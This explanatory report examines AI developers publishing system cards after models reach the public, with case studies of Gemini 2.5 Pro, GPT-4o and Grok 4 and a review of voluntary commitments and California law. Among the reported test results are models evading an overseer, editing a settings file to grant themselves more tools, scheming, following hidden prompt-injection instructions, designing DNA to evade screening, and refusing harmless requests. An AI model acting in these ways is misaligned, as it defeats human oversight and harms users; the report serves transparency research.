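# Publishing AI system cards after release instead of at launch

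## What a system card is and when it counts as late

A system card is a public report in which an AI developer describes what a system can do, how the developer tested it for dangers, what safeguards are in place and which risks remain. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish system cards for their most capable models. Google calls its similar reports model cards. Some developers have published theirs days, weeks or months after the public could use the model. Developers open a model to users in steps, so how late a card is depends on which step one counts from.

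### From model cards to system cards

Model cards came before system cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recommended that anyone who releases a trained machine-learning model release documentation with it. The proposed card was one to two pages long, with nine headings: basic details of the model, intended use, factors that might change its performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The paper also recommended breaking down the results by group (age, sex, skin type and so on), because a model that does well on average can still fail badly for some people.

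Timing was part of the argument from the start. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that systematic errors in commercial face-recognition systems came to light only after the systems were in use and the people affected had spoken up. One of their worked examples is a program that rates online comments for toxicity. Some users noticed that its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that makers might find some of these biases earlier if cards were a standard part of launching such tools. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) sums up this line of work as the principle that an AI system should "travel with structured documentation".

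People rarely use a model by itself, though. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, compare a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. ChatGPT is a model plus an interface, connections to other tools, filters and monitoring, and any of these can make the system safer or more dangerous. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) at Meta proposed "system cards" that would describe a system's components, how they interact and what data they use. The proposal focused on systems that rank and recommend posts. *System Level Transparency of Machine Learning* explains that models in these systems feed signals into other models, so describing each model may not explain what the user sees. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work*, Meta hoped that both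 experts and ordinary users could understand the cards.

The name has since spread to different kinds of documents, and nobody has set a standard format. Sidhpurwala and colleagues count 22 system cards from Meta, mostly plain explanations of how Facebook and Instagram order their content, alongside the long safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish under the same name. Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve a similar purpose. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes its own as "simple, structured overviews" of how the company designed and evaluated a model.

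A document can be titled a model card and still contain little about the model's risks. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined ten model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. All ten covered the quality of the data, the training or the results, but they rarely covered safety and security measures. A card like that could come out on launch day without helping readers understand what might go wrong. In this report, a document therefore counts as a system card only if it covers the capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and known risks of the version of the model that the public gets.

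### Inside one card: Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, is more than 190 pages long, roughly a hundred times the length that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind.

About forty of those pages report ordinary capability tests in programming, mathematics, web research, office work, health care and other areas. Prospective customers can use these results to see what the model is good for. Anthropic found the model stronger than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in every area, with the largest gains in coding, computer use and long office tasks.

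The dangerous-capability tests measure whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets the thresholds. A model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it can stand in for scarce world-class experts. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.59, against an expert average of 0.221. Another test measured whether it could design DNA fragments that get past DNA suppliers' screening. It succeeded for 7 of 10 pathogens on at least one screening method, fewer than the 10 needed to raise even the lower level of concern.

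On the automated CB-2 tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a sister model, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 the weaker of the two, partly because of a small trial in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one of its two attempts and nothing in the other. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 does not cross the CB-2 threshold, and readers can see the evidence behind that conclusion. Anthropic also disclosed that it held no sessions in which human experts probed the model for biological risks, on the ground that Opus 5 did not advance beyond Mythos 5.

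The safeguards come next. Some are trained into the model, such as refusing certain requests. Others are outside it and include programs that screen conversations as they happen, controls on who gets exemptions, and rewards for people who report ways past the defences. The settings can be quite fine-grained. Opus 5's safeguards allow it to search source code for security flaws but block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often need. The OpenAI *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why the distinction between model and system matters when reading results. OpenAI tested challenging prompts on the model without the surrounding safeguards, and it warns that its tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) measure only one layer of protection.

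Outside testing takes up less room. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's hacking abilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend). For the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also reports findings from the research organisation METR.

Last, the card explains why the developer thought it acceptable to release the model. For Opus 5, Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk very low and kept the weapons-related protections it had used for Opus 4.8. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section called "Release decision process", where Anthropic states that the testing it describes informed the deployment.

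### Stages of access, lag and gap

Access to a new model usually widens in stages, starting with the developer's employees. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use, then restricted that use for a period before making the model more widely available to staff as a coding assistant. Selected partners may get access next. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers to follow "in the coming days". The developer may then offer a preview, which is public access labelled experimental or unfinished. The final stage is general availability, when the developer declares the product final and supports it fully.

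This report counts a model as released on the first day the public can use it, whatever the developer calls that access. The lag is the number of days from release to the first published card that covers the model. The gap is the period when the public uses the model without a card.

An invented example shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose a developer publishes a card on 13 April, and access to the model widened as follows:

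| Stage | Date | Lag if this stage counted as the release |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 5 January | 98 days |
| Selected partners | 2 February | 70 days |
| Public preview | 2 March | 42 days |
| General availability | 20 April | none: the card came 7 days early |

The developer can truthfully announce that it published the card a week before general availability, but someone who signed up for the preview on its first day, 2 March, used the model for six weeks without one. Under the definition above, the lag is the 42 days from that date until the card appears.

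If the count started at general availability, a company could postpone the card indefinitely by keeping the "experimental" label on a model, since the developer chooses the label. Preview users may know they are trying something unfinished, but they can't learn from the label which risks the developer found. In a footnote to its list of model cards, Google DeepMind explains that Gemini 2.0 Pro has no row because the company released it "as an experimental model only".

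Leaving internal and partner use out of the count is harder to justify on grounds of risk, because OpenAI's own safety framework required safeguards for Astra even inside the company. The reason has more to do with who depends on publication, since partners can ask for test results before signing anything, while the public has only what the developer publishes.

The lag is negative when a card comes out before the model's public release. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to cybersecurity firms, the card was already public, so Zvi Mowshowitz could review it in detail in *Claude Mythos* (2026) before any public release. A model that never gets a card has no measurable lag, so an average over published cards leaves out the worst cases.

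The date listed for a card may not be the date it was first published. Google DeepMind's list has a column headed "Published or updated", and every date in it is marked as an update, so the entry of 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro does not show when the first version came out. OpenAI keeps a change log for the Astra card, which makes any delay easier to measure. The company published the card on 3 September 2026 and extended it to cover two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix added on 22 September.

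### When the tests ran, when the developer decided, when the public could read

A late card does not show that the developer rushed the model out untested, although people who complain about one often mean this, and it may be true in a given case. Testing, the decision to release and the publication of results have separate dates, and the lag does not depend on when the tests took place. In the invented example, the developer might have finished its safety tests on 30 January, decided on 25 February to open the preview, and published the results on 13 April. The tests would then have ended a month before the public could use the model. If the tests had instead taken place in the second half of March, after release, the lag would still be 42 days. In both cases, an outsider sees a model in use and no card during the gap, and the card will distinguish them only if it dates its tests.

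In practice, testing is also spread across a model's training. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots (saved versions of a model in training) and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The card's results come from the final snapshot unless it notes otherwise, but the failed protein-design attempts came from an early one. "Tested before release" can therefore mean that the developer tested the version it released or only a related version. The developer should make the release decision after the last test that could change it.

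Publishing a card on time does not guarantee that its results are correct or complete. On 22 September, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's results on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the earlier run, and it added results on updated alignment tests. A card is also the developer's own account. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that its usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and recommended outside audits as well.

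### Must the card come first?

One answer is that people need to know a model's weaknesses while they are still choosing one. Mitchell and colleagues complained that would-be users had no way to understand a model's systematic effects before deploying it. In November 2026 OpenAI released a program that detects images of child sexual abuse, along with a card. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the program caught about 61.3% of such images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They argue that performance figures help an organisation decide how sensitive to make a detector and when to bring in a human reviewer. An organisation that installed the program without a card would have to make those decisions without the figures, and a card published a month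 later would not undo a month of missed images. Taken strictly, this view requires publication before launch day, because hardly anyone reads a 190-page card in the hour that access opens.

The other answer is that the tests must come before use, but the report may follow soon after. The argument is that protection comes from the testing, the safeguards and the decision based on them, and publishing a document changes none of these. Mitchell and colleagues place the card after a "careful review" that has already found that the benefits outweigh the risks. Some safety reporting is also separate from launches. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, but its Risk Reports, which assess all its models together, follow their own schedule. OpenAI's correction of its health results also suggests that a few more weeks might make a card more accurate. But neither company offers these practices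 as a defence of late cards, and OpenAI published the Astra card on launch day, so neither can be counted as supporting the argument. Until the card is published, users must trust that the tests came first, because the card is the document that would let them check. Someone would also have to define how soon the report must follow.

Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what a card is for. The readers listed by Mitchell and colleagues include organisations deciding whether to adopt a model and people affected by a model, who may use the card to pursue a remedy. For someone seeking a remedy, a complete card three weeks late is probably almost as good as a prompt one. But an organisation that had to choose in the first week can't use the late card until it next reconsiders its choice.

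## How late the cards have been

The best-known late cards came out between three weeks and three months after release. OpenAI published the card for GPT-4o, its main ChatGPT model of 2024, after 87 days, and Google published the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro after 22. Google's delay was shorter but caused more argument, and it is better documented. Google released the model's safety results in instalments between April and June 2025, while reporters kept asking for them, so it is possible to trace what the public could know about the model from week to week.

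### Gemini 2.5 Pro: the first 22 days

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* lists limited free access through the Gemini app and website and through Google's developer services. Google had not yet published a card when, according to TIME, it opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users within days of the release, explaining on X that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

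On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, told Fortune magazine that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson mentioned development evaluations and assurance evaluations, the latter run by staff outside the model's own team to inform the release decision. The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was experimental.

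Google had still not published a card by 9 April. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, contrasted the missing card with promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Fortune had also asked whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had examined the model, but Google didn't answer. It had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini to test.

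The two critics in the article had different complaints. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, said that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. That comparison fits a company that skipped its tests, and Google said it had not. She also said that responsible research includes being open about what a system can do, which holds whether or not Google tested the model. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, on AI governance, was more concerned with whether anyone could rely on the companies' word, and Google's assurance that it had tested the model does not address that. He argued that if companies couldn't publish the reports they had volunteered to provide by launch, they were releasing models too quickly, and lawmakers would have to write requirements that companies could not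 avoid.

### The card of 16 April

Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model on 25 March. By then the model was labelled "Preview", but it was the same model, and Google later changed the version name in the card to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)".

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has seven numbered pages, though press counts range from six to eight. One full page compares the model with five competing models on twelve benchmarks. The safety results are in a small table of five automated tests, each reported as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The new model's rate of breaking Google's content rules was 3.6 percentage points lower for text and 4.2 points lower for images, and it followed instructions better. Google did not give the starting rates, so readers can't check its statement that violations were "low".

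Google named two known safety limitations. The model sometimes refused harmless requests, and its refusals could sound "preachy". The card also lists tests covering weapons, hacking, AI research and deception under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, but gives no results. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

Whether such a document counts as a system card is a close call. It covers the model's capabilities, some safety tests, a list of safeguards and a few limitations, which is enough to count it as one and put the lag at 22 days. If a card must also include the dangerous-capability results, the lag runs to 28 April, which makes it 34 days.

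Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported the next day, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that Bankston called the card "meager" and saw a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. Gülen (2025) reported similar complaints in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*. Bankston thought results might be missing because Google had not finished its tests before release, or even by mid-April, or because it had finished them but decided to withhold the results until every Google user had the model. He also disliked Google's plan to publish a full safety report only once per "model family", because versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the underlying model. Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

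Google's documents do not settle which explanation is right. In the April card, Google wrote that it had run a range of evaluations before release, and it included the framework tests in the list that followed. In a later version, it wrote that its evaluations of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. Google would have had less need to argue from 2.0 if it had already run the full set of tests on 2.5, so Bankston's first explanation is perhaps a little more plausible. But this remains a guess, because neither version gives dates for the dangerous-capability tests on 2.5.

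### What Google added in April and May

Google added the missing results on 28 April, when it expanded the card to 17 pages. It revised the card again on 9 May to cover a newer version of the model.

For each danger, Google's framework defines a critical capability level, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google also sets an alert threshold well below that level. If progress is roughly gradual, a model that stays under the alert threshold gives Google reason to think that the next few models will stay under the critical level, at least until the next round of tests. Once a model passes the alert threshold, Google no longer has that reassurance.

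Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level, but it did pass the alert threshold for one. The May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) defines that level as a model cutting the resources needed for a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. Google thought revisions in the next few months might reach that level. It said it had accelerated its work on protections and would test models more often.

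Much of the evidence came from 48 hacking challenges, in which the model had to break into a simulated server and find a hidden piece of information. The March model solved 6 of the 8 easy challenges, which Google set at a college student's level, 11 of the 28 medium ones, and 4 of the 12 hard ones, which are at the level of an experienced security professional. Results in the other areas were less striking. On biological, radiological and nuclear questions, the model gave detailed technical answers but could not consistently get through the steps where a real project would stall. It passed 2 of 5 stealth tests, in which it had to pursue a devious goal without making an overseer suspicious, and 2 of 11 tests of whether it could work out its own situation and change it, for example by editing a settings file to give itself more tools.

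The alert was public by 9 May at the latest. It was probably public by 28 April, because Google marked its May additions as updates and the alert also appears in the older text around them. People who used the model from its first day therefore went without this information for between 34 and 45 days.

The best evidence that the information was material is that Google changed its testing schedule and its work on safeguards because of it. For most users, though, it would have been a weak reason to avoid the model, since Google still judged severe harm unlikely overall.

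The May version also changed some of what Google had told users in April. Using new evaluations, Google put the March model's improvement on image prompts at 0.8 points, down from 4.2, and its improvement on text at 7.0 points, up from 3.6. Google warned that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. It also corrected its results on AI research tasks, using a method from METR, and gave an average score of 0.73, where 1 is a good human solution. A few pages later, Google still put the model at "roughly 10-30%" of expert performance, so even six weeks after release, readers could get two quite different ideas of how good the model was at AI research.

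### The technical report of June

Google released the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. That same month, Google published the technical report it had promised since April, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), about three months after the public first got the model.

It repeats the spring's news about the cyber alert. The hacking scores had risen to 7 of the 8 easy challenges, 14 of the 28 medium ones and 6 of the 12 hard ones. The new figures cover versions up to early June, so the rise does not mean Google had understated what the March model could do. The scores also depend on the number of attempts as well as the model's skill, because the testers gave the model 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and counted one success as a solution.

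The prompt injection results, which appear in neither the April card nor the May version, would probably have been more useful to an ordinary business than the hacking scores. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, hoping the model will follow them. Google tried three attack techniques and measured how often the best hidden instruction from each got the model to leak sensitive information across 500 scenarios. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three techniques succeeded in 61.4%, 63.8% and 30.8% of scenarios. Gemini 1.5 Pro had done much worse, with rates from about 88% to over 99%. Still, a company that had connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to its staff's mailboxes in April would have wanted to know that two of the three techniques worked more than half the time.

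The technical report also has the first findings from outside testers. Google had mentioned these testers on 28 April but had not described their work. Several groups had access for some weeks and could turn the safety filters down or off. One group found the model about as capable of scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own) as other models, and not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm that way. Experts posing as attackers got accurate chemical and biological information from it, but the steps were too general to carry out. Another group reached a similar conclusion about radiological and nuclear questions. The outside testers agreed with Google that the model was capable at hacking and much better at it than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

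The outside groups tested the version of 6 May, by which time the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks. Google states that this programme did not test the final version, which the company declared finished in June. The published outside findings therefore don't cover that version or the one people tried in March.

### The lawmakers' letter

Google still had not said who the outside testers were. On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK is an activist group whose volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign. The signatories came from more than ten parties and included members of both houses at Westminster and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, was among the signatories. The count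 has since risen to 63.

They accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" and demanded that it treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever the label. They also demanded that Google publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models, name the government agencies and independent groups that test each model, and say exactly when the testing took place.

The letter says the first card appeared "a month later", but the lag was 22 days. PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, gives the right date. It accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, by publishing late and leaving outside testing out of the first card. It uses the word "explicitly" only for the breach of another promise, to explain whether governments take part in testing. PauseAI thus considered the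 silence about testers a clearer breach than the delay.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that its models go through rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Five months after the model's release on 25 March, Google told TIME that its outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had shared the model with the British institute only after the release. The signatories are unlikely to have welcomed that timing.

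The British government had been milder when the minister Feryal Clark was asked to assess Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a written answer to Parliament on 7 July, titled *Google* (Clark, 2025), she replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the AI Security Institute was in discussion with the major developers.

Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, wondered what could stop a company with Google's resources from having the report ready on launch day, and attributed the delay to priorities. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had picked Google partly because DeepMind is based in London, but was also concerned about other companies.

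### GPT-4o, deep research and Grok 4

OpenAI's lapses came earlier. It gave GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, including free ones, on 13 May 2024 and published the system card 87 days later, on 8 August. The launch announcement did include OpenAI's main finding that the model posed no more than a "medium" risk in any category of its safety framework, with the details to follow in a card.

The lag also depends on which part of the model is considered. OpenAI held back GPT-4o's new voice features at launch and began giving them to a small group of paying subscribers only at the end of July. The card was therefore almost three months late for text but little more than a week late for voice, which most subscribers did not have yet. Much of the card concerns voice, including rare cases in which the model began to imitate the user's voice. Its most notable finding for text was that GPT-4o had narrowly reached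 the medium risk level for persuasion. Kahn and Nolan write that the safety evaluation showed certain risks, but below the threshold at which OpenAI would have considered the model unsafe to release.

Deep research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web at length and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan and said it had done "rigorous safety testing". It did not publish the card until 25 February, when it also opened the tool to people on cheaper plans. Pro subscribers had therefore waited 23 days for the card (22 by TIME's count). In it, OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. As with the cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developer believed its model was still below a risk threshold but approaching it, and told the public some weeks after the first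 users had access.

The publication date of Grok 4's card is unclear. Elon Musk's company xAI released the model to paying subscribers and software developers on 9 July 2025, and the card is dated 20 August, 42 days later. But on 29 August TIME reported that xAI had still not released any safety report for Grok 4. Either the magazine missed the card or xAI published it after the date it carries, in which case the lag was at least 51 days. The short card covers the model's willingness to help with harmful requests, its tendency to deceive, and its knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. Grok 4's first users had no safety report from xAI, not even a thin one like Google's of 16 April.

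The table lists these cases alongside some releases whose cards were published on time. It includes only selected releases, so it can't show how often cards are late. Among the late cases, the dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro are the most certain. The dates for GPT-4o and deep research are the ones usually given and could be off by a day.

| Model | Release | First card | Lag in days | Form of access at release |
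|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 (text) | ChatGPT, including free users; new voice features later |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | Pro subscribers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | "Experimental", with limited free access |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | Paying ChatGPT users |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 (disputed) | 42 or more | Paying subscribers and developers |
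| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | ChatGPT, including free users |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 | Public preview |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 0 | General |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 | Selected organisations first, then paying users |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September 2026 | By 13 October 2026 | Not established | Restricted at first |

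OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a safety report on the same Wednesday in April that Google published its late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February, however, OpenAI had published its report for deep research more than three weeks after launch. In the same week as the o3 release, it announced that it would not publish a report for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model.

### The record since November 2025

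Late cards seem to have become rarer at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's change is the clearest. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog credited it with publishing the card and safety results along with the model, after a long wait for them with the previous release. The reader was still disappointed that Google had not named its outside testers, which had been one of the parliamentarians' requests.

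Google DeepMind's list of model cards gives the date each card was last updated. A card's first version can't be newer than its last update, so if the listed date is the model's release date, the card was on time. This is true of the cards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (1 August 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) and the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September 2026). Google released Deep Think four weeks before the parliamentarians published their letter, so the letter can't be the whole reason for the improvement. Criticism in the spring may have had more influence, or Google may have had more time to prepare.

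The same reasoning works poorly for a card that Google may have revised after release, such as the one for Gemini 4 Argon. Google announced the model on 30 September 2026, with access restricted at first, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). The list dates the card to 13 October, but that date doesn't show whether the card was late. Google may have published a first version with the announcement and revised it two weeks later. Or there may have been no card until 13 October, in which case the lag would depend on whether the public could already use the model by then.

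Critics claimed in July 2026 that Gemini 3.5 had no report comparable to those of other leading models. Google's list includes cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash, dated 19 May 2026, and the smaller Flash-Lite, dated 21 July, but none for Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google shelved. The critics were therefore wrong if they meant that the released models had no cards. They may instead have meant that the cards were thinner than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, which can't be judged from the dates.

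Google has also continued to report cyber alerts. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, reproduces a passage from the Gemini 3.1 Pro card in which Google states that this model and Gemini 3 Pro both passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level. The list dates the 3.1 Pro card to 19 February 2026. The first users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had to wait at least 34 days for this kind of finding.

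Even in 2025, when some of its cards were late, OpenAI published most of them at launch. It also published the card for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model of 2026, on launch day. Anthropic publishes a card with each release.

The evidence of improvement is much weaker for Meta and xAI. Meta's card for Llama 4 in April 2025 was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and experts criticised it for the same reasons. Meta has since released Muse Spark, in April 2026, and xAI has released Grok 4.5 and 4.6. Without firm dates for these models' cards, it is unclear whether the two companies have followed Google's example. Leaving them out probably makes the industry's record look better than it is, since xAI has one of the longest lags in the table.

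The broadest comparison of the companies is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. The index does not fill that gap, because none of the 37 indicators it lists is specifically about when a safety report appears. The closest cover whether outside experts can test a model before its release and whether companies keep the promises they made in Seoul. A panellist could take late cards into account under the second of these, but the grade would not show it.

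For sharing information in general, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place overall to fourth, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. This was also the first edition of the Index for which xAI did not return the institute's survey.

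## What company promises and laws say about timing

When Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the model's release, critics accused it of breaking its promises, and Google replied that it had kept them. Both sides had a case, because the promises companies made in 2023 and 2024 called for reports on new models but set no deadline. California has had a deadline since 1 January 2026. The European Union also has one, but it covers a report that goes to a regulator and may never be made public.

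### The White House promises of July 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments by several AI companies, including Google and OpenAI. In the sixth, the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests of its fitness for deployment. The companies did not promise to publish the reports by a particular date.

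Critics can still find some support in the introduction, where the White House wrote that companies must make sure their products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and that this means testing them and making the results public. On one reading, publishing the results is part of what a company does before launch. But the passage may just list what safety involves, in no particular order, and it is not part of the commitments themselves.

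The reason given for the sixth commitment is a better argument against late cards. The companies acknowledged that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, but for three weeks users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had no card to learn these from. A late card therefore temporarily defeats the purpose of the promise without breaking its wording, which a company clearly breaks only by never publishing a card.

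The promise also applies only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers nearly every leading model since then, but if it means the day of each release, it covers only a model that beats all its rivals. Google could hardly exclude Gemini 2.5 Pro on either reading, because it had claimed that the model led common benchmarks. The "experimental" label is also a weak reason to exclude it, because the commitment concerns public releases and has no exception for unfinished ones.

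The companies meant these commitments to last only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. A company could now argue that California's law has replaced them. That argument would be weak for the sixth commitment, because it covers bias and everyday limitations, and the risk assessments that California requires companies to report cover only catastrophic risks.

### The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments

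The G7 countries agreed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023, archived online by AGORA) on 30 October 2023. The code is voluntary guidance under which developers should publish transparency reports for "all new significant releases" and keep them up to date.

The G7 wanted developers to test at several points, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". The item on reports has no such phrase. Perhaps the drafters took prompt reports for granted, but the wording calls for testing before release and allows developers to publish the report afterward.

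The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed that before the next summit, in France in early 2025, it would release details of the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. Those thresholds belong in a company's safety framework, not in the card for a particular model. The companies also agreed not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds, and to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their commitments. Freshfields mentions no deadline for that transparency.

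PauseAI accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, perhaps because the promise didn't require Google to publish the assessment by then. The British parliamentarians who wrote to Google in August 2025 in effect asked it for two things the Seoul text lacked, a fixed definition of "deployed" and a timetable for reports. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card 87 days after releasing the model, but the Seoul commitments bear on that delay only indirectly, because they came out eight days after the release.

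### California's deadline

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website no later than the moment it deploys a new frontier model. The same deadline applies when a developer deploys an existing model that it has substantially changed. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

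Under this law, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, so a model can exceed the threshold through later training even if the model it came from did not. The definition does not consider how well the model performs. When OpenAI declined to publish a report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 on the ground that it was not a frontier model, it was judging how advanced the model was. In California the same claim would now depend on how much computing the developer used, which outsiders often don't know. The legislature seems to have noticed this problem. It told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify which models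 they cover.

The contents of the report depend on the developer's size. Every frontier developer must give seven basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

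The information SB 53 requires at launch could fit on a few pages. A developer could publish those pages on launch day and the full system card a month later, and still meet the deadline. Google's prompt injection results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, would probably not have been due at launch, because they concern leaks of sensitive information, which are rarely catastrophes as the law defines them. The deadline also doesn't cover a large part of a card like the one for Claude Opus 5.

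Developers may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not let them postpone the report for the same reasons. A developer worried that a virology result would help people cause harm must redact it and publish the rest on time.

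### When a model counts as deployed

Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access doesn't count as deployment if its "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model.

| Stage of access | Deployed under SB 53? | Transparency report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | No, since no third party has the model | No |
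| Outside safety testers | No, if evaluation is the main purpose | No |
| Selected customers who use the model in their work | Yes | Yes, by the first day of their access |
| Public preview | Yes, unless evaluation is the main purpose | Yes |
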